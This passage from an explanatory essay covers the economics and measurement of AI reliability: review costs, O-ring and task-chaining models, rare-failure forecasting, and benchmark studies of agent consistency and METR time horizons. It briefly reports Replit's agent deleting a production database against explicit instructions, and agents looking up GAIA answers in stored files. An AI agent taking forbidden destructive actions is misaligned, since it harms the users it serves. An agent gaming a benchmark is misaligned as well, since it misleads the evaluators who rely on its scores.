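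A win rate also differs from a success probability, because a report can be worse than a professional's and still be good enough to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a person redid only the deliverables rated "bad" or "catastrophic", the share of tasks redone would fall from 61% to at most 18%, and GPT-5 would make the work about 2.4 times cheaper instead of 1.18 times.

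About 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is up to 1.8% of all tasks. At that rate, the $86 review pays for itself if a catastrophe costs more than about $5,000, even if no other failure does harm. The researchers acknowledge that the published savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. All four models are now out of date, and a newer model's win rate would change the result much more than its price would.

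### When there are too few reviewers

The formulas assume that the user can always buy another review at the same price, but a company has only so many people who can do reviews. Suppose a team has 1,000 units of labour, enough to do 10 of the tasks in the worked example by hand. If the team instead reviews a model's work and repairs the failures, it can complete 33 tasks with a model that succeeds 90% of the time and 48 with one that succeeds 99% of the time. Even with a perfect model, it could complete at most 50 if it still reviewed everything.

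*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before merging. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

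The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, and that the rest of the increase came from company-wide changes. By April 2026, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
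|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company had in effect replaced human review with cheaper automated checks on about a third of its changes. The models were no longer a trivial expense, as spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request.

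Whether the company was right to cut back on human review depends on how many faults got through and how much harm they did. The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, or a serious fault that nobody has found yet.

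Human review also got slower. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They needed no more rounds of revision than the others, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to overloaded reviewers. The company was a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and the researchers did not control who adopted the tools or when.

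### The O-ring model

When a product depends on many steps, making one step more reliable is worth more if the others are reliable too. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production around this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's summary of the model, in which the failure of any one step makes the whole process fail, so improving any step makes improvements to the others more valuable.

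If a product is worth V when every step succeeds and nothing otherwise, its expected value is

V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the chance that one step succeeds. Take a product worth 1,000 that needs ten steps. If nine of them succeed 90% of the time, raising the tenth from 90% to 99% adds 35 to the expected value. If the nine succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 82.

This means that the more reliable the rest of a firm's process is, the more reliable a model has to be before automating a step is worthwhile. Suppose a machine that succeeds 95% of the time could replace a person who succeeds 99% of the time at one of the ten steps, saving 25 in wages. If the other nine steps each succeed 90% of the time, the switch reduces expected value by about 15, which is less than the wages saved. If they each succeed 99% of the time, the reduction is about 37, and the firm is better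 off keeping the person.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, and a firm may do best by automating several at once even though machines improve gradually. Workers can earn more under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, forecasts that add up the risk of automation task by task overstate how many workers will lose their jobs. All of these results are theoretical.

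The O-ring model assumes that one failure ruins the product. Inspecting parts between steps reduces the damage, because a firm that catches a bad part early loses only that part, but each inspection costs money.

### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, worked out where a firm should put its checks. In their model, a worker asks an AI system to do a step, checks the result and tries again until it is right. If each check takes time t and the system succeeds with probability q, the worker spends t/q on average. The worker can also let the system do several steps in a row and check only the final output, which takes

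t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

on average, where t is the time to check the last step. The whole chain succeeds less often than any single step, but each attempt needs only one check.

Their example has three steps:

| | Time by hand | Time to check once | AI success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Choosing the cheaper method for each step separately gives the first two steps to the person and the third to the AI system, at a total cost of 35.4. Having the system do all three costs 15.6. It succeeds at all three only about one time in four, but a failed attempt wastes only 4 units of checking. Although the system usually fails at step 2, it still does that step, because stopping for a person to do it would mean checking or redoing step 1 as well.

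A low success probability can therefore be valuable when the work is slow and checking it is quick. This assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. The researchers note that adding a little checking time for each extra step would not change the basic result. In the GDPval estimates, reviewing a finished piece of work took more than a quarter as long as doing it.

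Better AI brings uneven gains in this model, as it did in the worked example when review became unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues consider a case with an easy step, which AI completes with probability α, and a hard step, which it completes with probability α¹¹, where α measures AI quality. Until α reaches 0.5, the firm does both steps by hand at a cost of 14. As α rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and the cost falls to 10.3. Above 0.92, it chains the two steps, and the cost falls to 4 as α approaches 1. The last 8 points of improvement save 6.3, compared with 3.7 for the 42 points before them.

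Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Within a job, the tasks that people gave to AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict. When similar tasks appeared in different jobs, people were more likely to use AI for the task in jobs where they also used it for the neighbouring tasks. These findings support the idea of chaining, although a language model had to supply the order of the tasks for one of the two datasets. The analysis did not test whether gains jump at the thresholds, which would require following firms as AI improved.

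### Rare failures in many uses

A single user will probably never see a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each use. In a million uses, though, it will happen once on average, and the chance that it happens at least once is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial but still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. Testing alone can't easily rule this out because, by the rule of three, showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure.

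Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test request produces a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are very low, but the highest one rises predictably as the number of requests grows. They used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The forecast assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested range, and that the test requests resemble the ones real users will make.

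The number of uses doesn't change the expected cost per use. In the worked example, a company with a million tasks and a 99.9% success rate would pay 3.1 million without review and 21.1 million with it. Without review, about a thousand failures would go unnoticed. If those failures harm customers who can't make the company pay, the company's costs will understate the value of reliability. The expected cost can also mislead if many failures have the same cause and happen together, or if a single failure could bankrupt the company.

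### Whether cheaper models catch up

The value of a higher success rate also affects how long a leading developer can stay ahead. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on training grows every year with one whose budget is fixed. Even the fixed budget buys more each year, because chips and training methods improve for everyone.

They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the success rate on a fixed task. On a measure with no maximum, such as task length or the number of nines, a lead lasts unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. In their analysis, the number of nines grows with the logarithm of computing power and task length grows faster still, so a lead in either can keep widening.

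This is why better models gradually stop mattering to one of Fogelson and colleagues' two software engineers, who regularly reviews the agent's code, but not to the other, who wants longer tasks done. The table shows both measures, using the paper's growth rates, which come from earlier research. The leading model's task length at 50% success doubles every seven months, and the cheaper model follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The cost columns apply the worked example above to a one-hour task.

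| Years from the start | Leading model's success on a one-hour task | Cheaper model's success | Cost with leading model | Cost with cheaper model | Ratio of task lengths at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 100 (by hand) | 100 (by hand) | 1 |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 32 | 65 | 9 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 5 | 29 | 73 |
| 12 | 99.997% | 99.1% | 1 | 19 | 620 |

Between years 4 and 12, the gap in success rates shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than 1. The gap in cost shrinks only from 33 to 18, because the leading model stops needing review years before the cheaper one does. The cost gap eventually closes, since neither model can cost less than 1, but the ratio of task lengths never stops growing. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast, because they extend a trend for twelve years and use METR's curve at success rates where nobody has tested it.

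Fogelson and colleagues give chess as a case where cheap systems have already caught up. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger program. But where a contract goes to whichever model does best, even a tiny lead can win the whole contract. Cheaper models would catch up more slowly if the leading developers kept their improvements in training methods secret, and sooner if those developers could no longer earn enough to keep raising their spending.

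Fogelson and colleagues derive their figure of 90 times as much training compute for each halving of the loss from a scaling law. The loss, without the part that no model could remove, falls as a power of the computing power C:

loss = A × C^(−a)

When the probability of an error in an answer of T tokens is small, it is about loss × T, so halving the error rate means halving the loss. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, that takes about 90 times as much compute. The factor is 2^(1/a), where a is about 0.154. By the same formula, adding one more nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about 3 million times as much compute.

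The estimate assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and that the developer chooses the best balance of model size and training data. It also holds training methods fixed and leaves out reinforcement learning, written reasoning, tools and repeated attempts. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If better methods doubled the exponent, halving the error rate would take only about 9.5 times as much computing power.

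Actual progress has been faster than this estimate implies. At the growth rates in the paper, spending, chips and better methods together multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year, so the error rate would halve every 22 months. But task lengths have doubled every seven months, which under the p^n formula implies that the error rate per step halved every seven months. The techniques that the estimate leaves out probably explain part of the difference, and agents getting better at repairing their mistakes may explain another part.

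## Whether reliability has kept pace with average accuracy

Two groups have measured whether AI agents' reliability has kept pace with their accuracy, and their results seem to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. METR found that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast as the length of tasks they complete half the time. Both results can be true of the same models because the groups use different measures.

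### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people. They divide it into four parts:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs of a task are. It averages three scores, for whether the runs have the same outcome, whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.
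- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, injected faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of tool calls, and changed field names and date formats in the data.
- Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. The agent rates its confidence after each task. The score is one minus the average squared difference between that rating and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
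- Safety is one minus the chance that the agent breaks a rule times the average severity of the violations. Another language model judges both.

The overall score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that caused catastrophic harm in 1% of cases could still have a high average. One of their examples is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to.

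Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the airline part of τ-bench simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

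Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were mostly no better, and sometimes worse, at telling which tasks they had failed.

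### Where the small gain comes from

The tracker gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. These are for the least and most reliable of the 15 agents:

| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Robustness was already close to its maximum for the weakest agent, so a third of the overall score had almost no room to rise. Comparing the steepness of the two trends is therefore misleading. The more reliable agent closed 58% of the distance between 0.69 and a perfect reliability score, and 70% of the distance between 16.7% and perfect accuracy. Reliability is still behind on this comparison, but not by much. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92, so the more accurate agents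 are nearly always the more reliable ones.

More than three quarters of the difference between the two agents comes from predictability, and that score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have a predictability score equal to its accuracy. An agent could also score well by reporting the same confidence on every task. If the most reliable agent had always reported its average success rate, 74.6%, it would have scored 0.81, compared with its actual 0.84. Only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by always reporting their own average success rate. The rise in predictability therefore mostly reflects higher accuracy and less overconfidence, and an agent's confidence is still a poor guide to which results a user should check.

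### How the consistency score treats accuracy

The score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the probability of success on a task. An agent that fails every time gets the maximum score, so a weak agent can start with a high score that falls as the agent improves.

To see how much this matters, we can estimate pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row on the same task, from the tracker's figures. With five runs per task, it is

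accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a first success. The table shows this chance for four of the agents, along with the share of variance within tasks, which measures how much the outcome depends on the attempt.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Second success after a first | Variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
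| 16.7% | 0.80 | 63% | 45% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% | 56% |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 84% | 34% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 95% | 24% |

The least accurate agent in the table has almost as high a consistency score as the most accurate one. But after solving a task once, it has only a 63% chance of solving it again, compared with 95% for the most accurate agent. Reliability, measured as the chance that a success will repeat, has therefore improved much more than the consistency score has. Part of this improvement follows directly from higher accuracy, but the most accurate agent also has the lowest share of variance within tasks, a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

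The two middle rows support a different claim by Rabanser and colleagues, that two equally accurate models can differ in reliability unless their accuracy is nearly perfect. They make this claim in response to an objection they expect from critics, that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Both agents in these rows have accuracy near 50%, but one is much more likely than the other to repeat a success.

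The researchers also found that small models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But the way failures are scored may also explain this finding, because a small model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect consistency score.

Even so, this choice can't account for most of the small gain in overall reliability. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so raising it from 0.55 to 0.87 adds less than 0.04.

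The February preprint had a more serious mistake in its formula, which gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored the same as one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives these 0.36 and 0.04. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, either in a file stored with the task or on websites that had copied them. An agent that looks up the answer will seem more accurate and more consistent than it is, so the final version, which blocked access to these sources, is better evidence than the preprint. The researchers say their main conclusion still holds after the changes.

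Results also vary by benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark, where the model succeeded 79.5% of the time, and 0.61 on the other, where it succeeded 62.8%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the share of Sierra's banking tasks solved in all four attempts rose almost as much as average accuracy. A model gets no credit on this measure for failing a task every time.

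The Princeton comparison stops at models from May 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It also used only one agent setup per benchmark and ran models at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### One success in fifteen research runs

Agents are much less reliable at open-ended research. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the code and data from five award-winning machine-learning papers published in 2025, but removed the method each paper had proposed. Agents had to invent their own methods, run the experiments and beat the older methods included with the code. *ResearchGym* graded the results with the original papers' scripts.

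An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of the five problems three times. It beat the older methods in one run out of 15 and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In its one successful run, on explaining predictions about time series, it also did better than the method in the original paper. In other runs the agent gave up on experiments too early, managed its time badly or was overconfident in weak ideas. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues report a similar gap between best and typical results for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and for Codex with GPT-5.2.

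The agent's average success rate was only 6.7%, or one success in 15 runs. That result is compatible with a success probability anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only five problems. The experiment shows that an agent's best result can be far better than its usual one. It can't show whether reliability has fallen behind accuracy over time, because it tested only models from one short period.

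### Horizons at 50% and 80%

Ord notes that in METR's original 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's first paper on horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write that the growth seems to come mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

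The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which is some evidence that reliability has kept pace with average accuracy. Both horizons for a model come from the same fitted curve, but METR fits a separate slope to each model. If newer models had steadily flatter curves, the 80% horizon would have grown more slowly than the 50% one.

The 50% horizon has since grown faster. METR re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The relation between the two horizons can vary considerably from model to model.

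| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | a quarter |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 70 minutes | a tenth |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | three to four hours | at most a quarter |

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 12 to 16 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and its 50% horizon is at least 16 times as long, so reliability does not appear to have fallen far behind. The difference was larger between the first two models, where the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. Mythos Preview's exact 50% horizon is uncertain because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true figure is well above 16 hours, the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon.

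### How both findings can hold

A model's horizons can grow greatly while its consistency on a given task ends up the same. Suppose a model's 50% horizon rises from 15 minutes to 4 hours, and its success rate follows METR's curve with the slope of 0.87 used earlier. Its 80% horizon also grows sixteenfold, from 3 minutes to 49. On a one-hour task, its chance of success rises from 23% to 77%. But its outcome consistency on that task is 0.29 both before and after, because a model that fails 77% of the time gets the same score as one that succeeds 77% of the time. METR would therefore report that reliability had kept pace, even though the consistency score had not improved.

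Users who give better models harder work may also see little improvement. At first, the model in this example has between a 20% and an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 3 to 74 minutes. Later, it has the same range of chances on tasks of 49 minutes to about 20 hours. These tasks are longer, but the longest is still about 24 times the length of the shortest. Someone who keeps choosing tasks near the limit of what the model can do will find it as unpredictable as before, even though it has become much more reliable at every task they used to give it.

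The kind of work probably matters too, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Rabanser and colleagues found more progress in the structured setting of τ-bench than on GAIA, where agents have to navigate the open web. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, horizons on software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months, while the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. Failures in driving have to be very rare, which might be one reason for the slower progress, but driving differs from software in many other ways.

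### How the choice of success rate changes a forecast

A forecast based on METR's trend has to specify how often the model must succeed. If the curve keeps its shape as horizons grow, a model that can do a task half the time is followed, after a fixed delay, by one that can do it more reliably. The delay is

doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / horizon at the higher success rate)

Ord applied this reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, a difference of two doublings. At seven months per doubling, the delay was 14 months. The table gives the delay for several cases, using the curves from the earlier comparison of horizons.

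| Success rate and curve | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, logistic | 1/5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 99%, constant hazard | 1/69 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99%, logistic | 1/200 | 31 months | 54 months |
| 99%, Weibull | 1/1,160 | 41 months | 71 months |

Faster growth in task horizons shortens every delay in proportion, so the choice between 50% and 80% reliability matters less than it used to. At 99%, however, the choice of curve alone changes the estimated delay by well over a year. If horizons double every four months, each further nine of reliability would take another 13 months with a constant hazard, 15 months on the logistic curve and 22 months on the Weibull curve.

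The reliability required can change a forecast considerably. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, models would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long task (about 167 hours of work) in mid-2027 and an 80% chance in the spring of 2028. They would reach 99% in early 2030 on the logistic curve and in late 2030 on the Weibull. These dates only illustrate the arithmetic, but two people who agree about the trend could give dates more than three years apart if one wants a useful assistant and the other wants to leave the work unchecked. Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI systems would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, and the trend they reported is for 50% success.

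The delay at 80% also depends on which model's ratio is used. If horizons double every four months, the delay is 8 months when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 13 months when it is a tenth, as it was for Opus 4.6. Some of that difference may come from how METR fits the curve. If the largest changes Barry found with reasonable alternative methods applied in full to Opus 4.6, its delay would fall to about 7 months.

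These calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape. METR found that the slope was about the same for weak and strong models on its own tasks, on competitive programming problems and on a set of school mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and on a test of video understanding, the curve became flatter as models approached the top of the benchmark. A flatter curve means a longer delay. If the 99% horizon started at 1/200 of the 50% horizon, as the logistic curve implies, and doubled every eight months while the 50% horizon kept doubling every four, models would take about five years to do today's 50% tasks with 99% reliability. The delay would also grow by four months each time the task length doubled.

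The type of work can shift a forecast even more than raising the required success rate from 50% to 80%. Naam estimated that horizons are 30 to 40 times longer on METR's tasks than on real company work. If that gap stayed constant while horizons doubled every four months, models would succeed at company work about 20 months after they succeeded at METR's tasks of the same length. Part of that delay would only reflect the fact that METR times people who are new to the problem.
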